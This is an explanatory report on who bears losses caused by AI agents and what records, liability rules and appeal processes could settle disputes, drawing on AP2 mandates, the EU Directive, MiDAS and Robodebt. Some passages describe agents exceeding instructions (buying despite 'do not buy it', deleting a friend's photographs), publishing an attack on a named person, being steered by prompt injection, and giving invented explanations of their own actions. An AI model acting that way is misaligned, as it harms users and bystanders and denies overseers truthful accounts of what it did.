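It also does not remove the limits on suing for purely financial loss, which is loss that does not result from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone, partly because there would be no obvious limit on who could sue. The traveller's $250 is also a purely financial loss.

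California makes an exception where the claimant and the defendant have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder for late work on its premises, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The work was meant to affect that particular restaurant. By analogy, if an agent was told to move a patient's appointment and cancelled it instead, the patient might have a claim, but a stranger who wanted a hotel room the agent had booked would not.

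English law draws a similar line. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on the batches it could not start. French law has no general bar on recovering that kind of loss, so the result can depend on the country in which a bystander sues.

### Defective software in the EU

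From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which lets any individual claim compensation for certain kinds of damage from a defective product, whether or not they bought or used it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The definition of a product now includes software. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that covers AI systems and software supplied as an online service.

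The bystander would normally sue the provider as the manufacturer or, if the provider is based outside the EU, its importer or representative in the EU. An ordinary user is not liable under the Directive, but someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service can be.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This would be hard for an outsider to show without seeing how the agent worked, so the Directive helps in two ways:

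- Once the claimant has presented enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during normal use. It can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

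The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists only three types of damage that people can claim for: death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Suppose an agent tidying a shared online folder deletes a friend's family photographs. The friend could claim the recovery costs from the provider, but would have little to claim if a free backup restored the photographs. A freelance designer who lost client drawings from the same folder could not claim, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

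Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The traveller therefore gets nothing, and someone in Shambaugh's position would get compensation only if the article caused a medically recognized illness. The Directive makes it easier for bystanders to prove a claim, but it excludes the losses they are most likely to suffer from agents that book and publish. Where it applies, it provides compensation but does not require anyone to reverse the action.

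The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a claim over an older product falls under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The MJ Rathbun agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program, and its operator switched between models from several companies. A European claimant in a similar case might have to show which company's model was defective.

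### Should bystanders have to prove fault?

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if he was careful. The argument for applying it to agents is strongest when the victim is a bystander, because bystanders have no way to protect themselves. Users and merchants can take some precautions, but the owner of the deleted photographs had no say in which agent his friend used. The user and the provider benefit from the agent's speed, while under negligence law a stranger bears the loss from any accident that reasonable care would not have prevented.

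The economist Steven Shavell added in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a person who takes reasonable care pays nothing under a negligence rule, so he has no reason to consider how much harm he causes by doing the activity more often. An operator who runs a thousand well-supervised agents will cause more accidents than one who runs ten. Strict liability makes the larger operator pay more, while under negligence both may pay nothing.

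Defenders of ordinary negligence can answer that the worst cases involve obvious carelessness, such as letting an agent publish articles about named people without review and telling it not to ask. AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Strict liability could also fall heavily on hobbyists and small developers, who may have neither the money nor the insurance to cover damages.

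Another problem with broad strict liability is that it would cover many losses the law rightly ignores. If users had to pay for every loss their agents caused, the user whose agent booked the last room would owe the traveller $250, though she would owe him nothing if she had booked it herself. Any strict rule therefore has to specify which harms it covers.

One way to do so is to borrow from employment law. An employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them properly. A similar rule could make the user liable for an agent's act whenever the same act by a human employee would have been wrongful. It would cover the deleted photographs if a careful employee would have left them alone, but not the hotel room. It would also avoid the question of what an absent operator knew or could have foreseen. This seems better than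 a general rule of strict liability or negligence alone, though courts would have to decide what counts as carelessness or knowledge in software.

Bystanders who must prove negligence need better access to evidence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. EU law therefore helps claimants prove a case against the maker of a defective product, but they must rely on national law to sue a careless user.

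Neither standard helps a bystander who cannot find the defendant. For six days, Shambaugh had a strong complaint but nobody to bring it against. Platforms that allow agents to post could require a verified contact for the person responsible and keep it private unless a court orders its release. GitHub already holds that person responsible for the account but requires only a working email address.

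## What records would settle a dispute about an agent's action?

Even when everyone knows who ran an agent, they may be unable to prove what the user told it to do. In Luitel's example in Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt "but do not buy it", and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each hold an accurate record, but no record connects the charge to the user's instruction.

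This leaves the dispute open, because the retailer can suggest that the user ordered the shirt herself, or that the order came from another task in which she did ask the agent to buy one. To rule this out, she has to show that the charge came from the task in dispute. That may be difficult if the companies' records don't use matching labels. The retailer may recognize the provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may list the same customer under a different number.

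### Five elements of a linked record

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), a reprint of Luitel's article, lists five things that would be needed to connect the charge to the instruction.

| Element | In the shirt dispute | Where it would sit |
|---|---|---|
| A link between the user's account, the agent and the task | A signed record that this account gave this agent this job at this time | The provider creates it, and the retailer and payment service can check the signature |
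| Limits for this task | Search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent | With the provider, next to the user's original message |
| A reference that connects the records | A random number for this one job | In the records of all three companies |
| A check before each action | A comparison of the order with the limits | At the retailer's checkout |
| Records that reveal later changes | A log of each company's part in the task | With each company |

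The signature in the first row is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. For the last row, a company can store a hash of each log entry in the next entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. If someone edits Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. A company that controls the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest one.

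If all five elements are in place, the retailer should refuse the order. If the shirt arrives anyway, the records help show who made the mistake. If the limits prohibited buying, the retailer failed to apply them. If the limits allowed a purchase but the user's message did not, the provider translated the message wrongly. If the order has no task reference, it may have come from outside the task, perhaps from the user herself.

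### How Google's protocol records a purchase

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the payment companies. Older descriptions, such as one by PayPal, call the mandates Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.

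If the user wants the $600 hotel room and has her phone at hand, the booking goes as follows:

1. The hotel's system prepares the booking and signs it.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates.
3. A "trusted surface" displays them to the user. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, so the agent cannot change what she sees.
4. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
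5. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this booking.
6. The hotel checks the Checkout Mandate against the booking it signed and takes the payment. The hotel and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the booking the hotel signed, so nobody can later attach the user's approval to a different room. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a shopping protocol that works with AP2, says the Checkout Mandate must also include the merchant's signature on the terms. That would make it hard for the hotel to deny the terms it offered or for the user to deny the ones she approved.

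The record is different when the agent buys while the user is away. The user signs "open" mandates in advance, which can limit the merchants, items, price and date. These mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents both sets. Each company checks the purchase against the limits it receives and must reject any limit it does not recognize.

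AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a $199 pair of sneakers. The user limits the purchase to one shop, one model and a maximum of $200, and these limits expire after an hour. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs can require her to come back and confirm.

AP2 records permission to buy, so the user who said "do not buy it" would have signed neither mandate. If every company involved used AP2, the payment should fail. If a charge appeared anyway, the retailer would have no valid mandate to produce, which would be good evidence for the user.

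But an agent can also type a stored card number into an ordinary checkout page, where nobody expects a mandate, so the lack of one proves nothing. The retailer may not know that an agent placed the order. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, Amazon argued in its case against Perplexity that it could not tell the agent from a human user because the agent did not identify itself.

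### What a signature cannot prove

A signature cannot prove that the agent translated the user's instruction correctly. Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples, Italy, and his agent turns this into a price limit of $700 and a list of acceptable hotels, all in Florida. If he taps "approve" without noticing, the Florida booking will pass every check.

AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants, but doesn't specify how the agent works that out. The mandates' required fields do not include the user's original message. The built-in limits cover things like merchants, item numbers and amounts. None covers a city or the word "quiet", though developers can define new limits. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original message with the limits so that an investigator can compare them. Without it, the traveller's signature mostly helps the hotel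 and the provider in a dispute.

The signature may not be the user's own. AP2 allows her to sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, but it also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after obtaining her consent. Merchants then have to trust the provider. If she later says she never saw the approval screen, the provider's signature shows only that the provider claims she consented. A signature made with an outside credential would be much better evidence.

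A valid mandate doesn't rule out manipulation either. AP2's developers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text that misdirects an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and use the limits to cap the damage. If a hostile web page steers the agent to the worst hotel on the list, the mandates will show nothing wrong.

In a dispute, AP2 requires checks on the signatures, hashes and receipts. If these checks pass, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The protocol does not settle who bears the loss, and a mandate does not show whether the merchant delivered. A draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a way to attach evidence of delivery to AP2's records.

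### The card networks' formats and the Legal Context Protocol

The bank that handles the user's complaint may have only AP2's Payment Mandate, which shows the amount and the payee. The details of the purchase are in the Checkout Mandate, which the merchant and the agent hold. AP2's developers acknowledge that an automatic way to retrieve it would be very useful, but the current version does not provide one.

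The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for payments by agents and asked for feedback. The framework would let the companies in a card payment find out what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Mastercard has worked with Google to develop a format called Verifiable Intent. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*, an unofficial source, describes the format as portable evidence of the user's authorization that issuers, networks and merchants can verify.

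American Express plans a simpler arrangement, in which the agent sends it the user's instruction before the purchase. American Express would then already have the instruction when it decides a claim. But the arrangement covers only cards that American Express issues, while AP2 is meant to work with any card.

The Legal Context Protocol records the terms that the merchant offered and the agent accepted. It also holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). PYMNTS gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. She has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

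A record of the terms could hurt the user with the $600 room. It would show that the hotel told her agent the booking was non-refundable, so she could only argue that telling the agent was not enough. A record showing that the agent made a choice on its own may not help against a merchant like Target either. PYMNTS reports that Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

The user benefits most from a record that the merchant can read before the sale. The EU's revised digital identity rules, known as eIDAS 2, provide for electronic attestations that a website can check. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting* suggests that such an attestation could state what an agent may do for its user. If the attestation were marked "search only", a hotel that accepted a booking from the agent anyway could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent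 had authority to book.

### What an audit of 63 documents found

These formats mostly concern payments, but agents also edit files and change bookings. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, all released since 2020, to see which controls an outsider could identify. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

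| Feature | Documents in which it was clearly visible |
|---|---|
| Tool use: how the agent acts on other systems | 40 |
| Traces: records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Checkpoints: where a person or a rule can stop the agent | 6 |
| Independent validation: a check that does not rely on the agent itself | 4 |
| Recovery: a way to reverse or repair an action | 2 |
| Contestability: a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed | 1 |

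More than half of the documents clearly described traces. But a trace can lead to a correction, such as a refund, only if someone can obtain it and show it to a person with the power to fix the result.

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that describe how agents run in detail, so the sample doesn't represent agents in general. The audit also measured only what the documents described, not whether the controls work or whether companies have others they don't disclose, such as a good complaints team. Most of the sample was research papers, and researchers usually have no customers and so little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo report that the imbalance remained after they accounted for source type, which partly answers this objection. The figures are good evidence that people who write about agents pay little attention to redress, but weaker evidence of what users would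 find if they complained.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of its own action is weak evidence, because a language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text and can produce a plausible one without any record of the event. A user who finds an unexpected hotel booking will probably start by asking the agent why it booked the room, and the agent might reply that she approved it on Tuesday, whether or not she did.

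Turpin and colleagues tested models' explanations of their own answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves better, but a user can't easily tell a true explanation from an invented one.

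Shi and DiFranzo point out that the same system may act, explain the action, check the result and state its confidence in that result. A short summary can also leave out the decisive step. If the agent reports that it "found and secured a room", the user can't tell whether it noticed the words "do not book".

Better evidence comes from the software around the model, which can automatically log each command with the time, the permission used and the other system's response. The hotel's own log can confirm the entry. Investigators may still use the agent's account to work out where to look, but they should not rely on it to settle the dispute.

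### What the AI AGENT Act would require

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051. As Luitel describes it, the bill covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. These agents would generally have to record their actions for users in real time. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority and for keeping records that others can audit.

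The bill would not expressly require records that can be linked across companies' systems. In the shirt dispute, the provider would have a better record of what its agent did, but the retailer and the payment service would not have to keep anything linking their records to the provider's. A NIST standard could fill this gap if companies adopted it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

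NIST has begun related work without the bill. In February it published a draft concept paper on how an agent can prove its authority and connect it to a person. But the first stage covers only agents that operate inside organizations, where one organization can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it doesn't cover the shirt dispute.

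### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof matters most when the record is missing, because whoever bears it then loses. In a US debit card dispute, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorized, although it may only need to show that the user gave her agent access. In a chargeback, the merchant generally bears the loss unless it can show proper authorization and authentication, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which asks how a merchant can do that when an agent started the payment. AP2's Checkout Mandate is one answer, since it gives the merchant its own signed record.

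Goodwin sees the greatest legal risk in disputes between users and the providers whose agents make payments on their behalf. The user normally has to prove her claim, but the provider holds the instruction, the limits and the log. If she sues, a US court can order the provider to hand them over. If the provider deliberately destroyed records it had a duty to preserve, the court can tell the jury to assume that those records would have hurt the provider's case. But few people will sue over a $30 shirt or even a $600 room.

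A fairer rule for small disputes would require the provider to produce the instruction and the log when a user complains, and would accept the user's account if the provider can't. Providers may object that users could invent instructions once the records are gone. Setting a fixed period for keeping records, and applying the rule only to complaints made within that period, would largely solve this.

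The rule would need an exception for people who run an agent on their own computers. They may hold the only log and can edit it before showing it to anyone. A merchant would be right to distrust the log unless someone else had received a copy or a hash of it at the time.

### How long should the records last?

AP2 does not specify how long each company must keep its mandates. UCP describes them as stored evidence of the user's consent, but they are useful only if they outlast the time allowed for a dispute. A US debit card user can report an error up to 60 days after her bank sends the statement, and the bank may then take 90 days to investigate. If the statement comes a month after the purchase, the records have to last about six months. A user in the EU has 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and a customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

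US banks must keep evidence of their compliance with Regulation E for two years, but this duty doesn't cover the message a user sent to her agent. For agents that make payments, 13 months would be a reasonable minimum for keeping records, with a longer period for any action already in dispute. The companies would also need to keep old public keys, because otherwise nobody could check older signatures after a key changed.

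The permission itself should expire much sooner than the record of it. In AP2's sneaker example, the agent has an hour to spend money, and the record of that permission can be kept for years without giving the agent more time. Luitel also wants the task reference to be short-lived, because companies could use even a random number to track a person across services. Companies could stop accepting the number once the job is done but keep it in their archives for disputes.

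Longer storage makes the privacy problem worse. A user might write, "Find me a room near the cancer clinic for under $700." Her bank needs to know the price limit but not the clinic. AP2 therefore lets the agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that each company needs and show the rest as hashes. A hotel can confirm that it was on the list of acceptable hotels without seeing the others. But someone has to store the hidden parts for later disputes, because nobody can recover the text from a hash.

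Shi and DiFranzo cite a finding by Chappidi and colleagues that keeping records for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and lead to resistance. This is a particular risk at work, where a log of everything an employee's agent did also records much of the employee's day. Employers could reduce this risk by letting managers open the log only when someone disputes an action.

### How can someone else get the part that concerns them?

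The hotel can keep its own Checkout Mandate and receipt, but the gym customer who lost his place on the waiting list has nothing similar. AP2's authorization model could in principle cover actions other than payments, but the current version defines mandates only for checkouts and payments. Even if the gym's system had recorded a task reference, Luitel's design would show it only to the companies taking part in the task.

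In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets the customer request a copy of his personal data from the gym and from any company that controlled the agent's use of it. The request is normally free. He also has a separate right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But he has to know which company to ask, and that company can withhold information if disclosing it would harm someone else's rights, so he might learn when an agent removed him but not whose agent it was.

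If he needs a name to sue, he may have to go to court. In England, he can apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 House of Lords decision. It can require a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who was responsible. The applicant usually pays the company's costs, so the order is poorly suited to small losses such as a place in a gym class.

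It would be easier for the gym to notify the member when he loses his place. The gym could tell him that another member's assistant had removed him, give him a reference number and explain how to object. It could use that number to find its full record without revealing the other member's name or instructions. The gym already has his contact details and can give him his place back.

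## What happens when people appeal automated decisions?

The gym could give the member his place back as soon as he complained, but few figures exist on how often people who complain about an agent get what they ask for. Researchers and regulators know far more about appeals against automated decisions to refuse a treatment, accuse someone of fraud or remove a post.

These appeals resemble disputes over agents because software acts first and the person affected has to object afterwards. They differ mainly in who can change the result. An insurer that wrongly refused to pay for an operation can approve it, but an agent's provider cannot return $600 that a hotel is holding. Insurers and benefits offices also apply written rules, so a reviewer can usually tell whether a decision was right. It is harder to judge whether an agent was right to book a particular hotel for a user who asked for a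 quiet one, because no written rules define "quiet".

### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits software from making decisions alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still contest the decision, give their side of the case and ask for a human to intervene.

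Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan because of a score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the check had actually used their data, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority decides how much it must disclose.

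The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. Companies may let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform the person and allow them to comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

These rights apply to only some of agents' actions. An employee fired by a human-resources agent could rely on them because losing a job is plainly significant, but losing a place on a gym's waiting list probably isn't significant enough. In the hotel example, the agent left the user with a bill, but it is debatable whether it made a decision about her at all.

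The US has no general right of this kind, so a person's options depend on the program that made the decision.

### Medicare Advantage: four million refusals

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for Americans who qualify for Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Nearly all members need their insurer's advance approval for some services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7 percent) in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. A partial refusal might mean approving 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions.

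Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, or about 470,000. The insurers changed at least part of their decision in 80.7 percent of these cases. About 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed.

An insurer generally has up to 30 days to decide an appeal over treatment the patient has not yet received, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. If it still refuses, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. KFF's figures cover only the insurer's review of its own decision.

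Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these refusals came from software. Insurers use AI to review requests, but the totals they report to the government don't separate automated refusals from others.

KFF suggests that some of the four in five refusals overturned on appeal may have been for requests that lacked necessary documents. Software that refuses an incomplete request may have worked correctly, even if the insurer approves the treatment once the doctor sends the missing page.

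The insurer Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51 percent. Centene may make more mistakes, or it may ask for more paperwork. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, required advance approval for far fewer services. Only 28.7 percent of its first appeals succeeded in 2022, with rates ranging from 22.2 percent for certain hospital outpatient services to 63.9 percent for medical equipment.

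### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes. It depends on both who appeals and how many decisions are wrong.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. Ten percent of the people who received wrong decisions appeal, and so do 1 percent of the others, perhaps because they misunderstand the rules or just dislike the result. The reviewers receive 50 appeals against wrong decisions and 95 against correct ones. If the reviewers never make a mistake, they overturn 50 of the 145, or 34 percent. The software's error rate is still 5 percent, and 450 of its wrong decisions remain in place.

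In general, let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *b* the share of correct decisions that people appeal. With perfect review, the overturn rate *V* is:

*V* = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

To work backwards from the overturn rate to the error rate, one has to know how much more often the wronged people appeal than the others do. An overturn rate of 34 percent is compatible with very different error rates:

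| Who appeals more often | Error rate |
|---|---|
| People with wrong decisions, ten times as often | 5% |
| Neither group | 34% |
| People with correct decisions, twice as often | 51% |

The case in the last row can happen in practice, because the people a system wrongs may be ill, short of money or unable to find old documents.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they reverse a share *s* of the wrong decisions they see and a share *f* of the correct ones, the formula becomes:

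*V* = (*eas* + (1 − *e*)*bf*) / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

Suppose the reviewers in the example catch only 80 percent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 10 percent of the correct ones. On average they would overturn 49.5 of the 145 appealed decisions, which is again 34 percent. An outsider who saw only the overturn rate could not tell these reviewers from perfect ones.

The Medicare Advantage figures allow an even wider range. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, they show only that at least 9 percent of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong, because people successfully appealed that share. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share would be 98 percent. That is hardly plausible, but the appeal figures alone can't rule it out. For the same reason, the claim that almost 90 percent of card disputes end in the consumer's favour doesn't establish how often merchants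 are at fault.

A better way to find the error rate is to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed. Michigan did something similar, but only after its software had accused tens of thousands of people.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraudulent benefit claims. The news site Bridge Michigan says the system was designed to operate without human oversight. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015.

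The state stopped people's benefits, took part of their wages and seized their tax refunds, and left them to contest the accusations afterward. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Carr writes that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the accusations that people challenged.

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of accused people who appealed, and many had no fair chance to. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

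Open Minds also reports that MiDAS had a 92 percent error rate, but this is an overturn rate, based on appeals that confirmed fraud in only 8 percent of cases. Other accounts give a figure of 93 percent, which is much closer to a true error rate. According to the Associated Press (2017), it came from a review of cases the computer had decided between October 2013 and August 2015, whether or not people had appealed. The two rates nearly match here because when almost every decision is wrong, almost any selection of appeals will consist mostly of wrong decisions.

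People accused of fraud through MiDAS sued in 2015. Under a separate agreement, the agency would send fraud decisions by post as well as email and keep delaying collection during appeals, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also repaid money while the 2015 case was in court, although Carr notes that many people spent it on legal fees for their appeals.

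Compensation for the other harm, such as lost homes, took much longer. The attorney general announced a settlement in October 2022, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A court approved it in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. About 3,000 people share $20 million, less than $7,000 each on average.

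### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed about ten times as many people. Benefits there depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax records that covered longer periods. Its software divided the recorded income evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns nothing for half a year while claiming benefits, then earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the other half. If the tax record shows only her annual total of A$20,800, the software averages it to A$800 a fortnight and calculates that she underreported her income in the first half and owes money. According to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by an Australian judge, people in this position had to provide details to contradict the figure, and in most cases no human took part in the process.

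The Australian government took repayments out of people's benefits, seized tax refunds, hired debt collectors and added a 10 percent "recovery fee". The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) found that between 2015 and 2019 the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

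Only 450 people had appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal by the end of March 2018, according to the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018), a press release that uses figures given to the Senate. The tribunal had decided 416 of these appeals. It cancelled the debt in 141 cases, or 34 percent, changed it in 10 and left it unchanged in 265. News coverage such as SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* put the one-third figure in the headline.

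This happens to be the same overturn rate as in the invented example, but the error rate was probably much higher. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. About 433,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action, or two-thirds, had such debts. The comparison is rough, because the appeals cover less than two years and some of the debts may have been based on payslips. Still, anyone who judged accuracy by the tribunal's results would have thought most of the debts were sound.

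One reason is that tribunal members disagreed about averaging. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned its use and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that using averaging to establish a debt was unlawful. The department found no grounds to challenge his ruling, but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people could not cite them. In May 2018 the department received an internal recommendation not to challenge another decision, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

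The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's view that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court to settle the question. An appeal could cancel one person's debt but did not help others with the same problem.

Repayment was slow. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and announced refunds in May 2020. In between, it kept collecting some of the debts. Sadler, in *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse*, attributes this partly to inadequate computer systems. The ombudsman's report on the refunds, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), adds that the agency had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so it had to identify them afterwards.

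Some people who had appealed and lost were worse off than people who had never appealed. In April 2021 the agency still had no way to refund certain debts that would have qualified for a refund if the tribunal had not upheld them. Manthorpe recommended that the agency find a way to refund them.

The government had refunded about A$708 million by the time of the first class action settlement, which added A$112 million. People received that money in 2022, an average of less than A$300 per eligible person. The lawyers later appealed, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028. Someone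 who lost money in 2016 may wait 12 years for the last of the compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the benefits agency not collect a debt while the person is disputing it. It also recommended creating a clear way to challenge automated decisions and publishing important tribunal rulings.

### Content moderation in the EU

Social media produces far more appeals than benefits or health insurance. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, suspend an account or make content harder to find. Users can complain to the platform for free. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission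 did not publish the total number of decisions alongside these figures, so they don't show what share users appealed.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it considered between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

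Overturn rates of 30, 52 and more than 75 percent don't mean that the platforms became less accurate. People who go to an outside body are a small and probably more determined group, and different reviewers may apply the rules differently. Appeals Centre Europe also decides for the user by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content. That is a sensible response to an uncooperative platform, but such a decision doesn't show that the platform was wrong to remove the post.

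The outside bodies have 90 days to decide a normal case, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025). By then, restoring a post may be worth little if it advertised a concert that has already taken place. A successful appeal also does not guarantee that the platform will restore the post, because the decisions are not binding and platforms only have to engage with the process in good faith, according to Courthouse News.

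The Act also lets people who report someone else's post challenge a platform's decision to leave it online. Courthouse News describes advocacy groups that submitted large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic content. A person attacked in an article written by an agent could use the same procedure if the article appeared on a platform the Act covers.

### When a person only confirms the machine's decision

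The appeal figures for health insurance and social media combine decisions by software with decisions by people. A platform may remove one post automatically and have a moderator review another before removing it. The overall overturn rate therefore can't show whether software makes more mistakes than people.

Michigan eventually reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that its software had made alone and found 85 percent of them wrong, according to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018). This later figure covers more cases than the 93 percent figure. Of another 22,589 findings in which a human had some involvement, 44 percent were wrong, which is still an indefensible error rate for accusations of fraud. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the agency may also have sent different kinds of cases to its staff.

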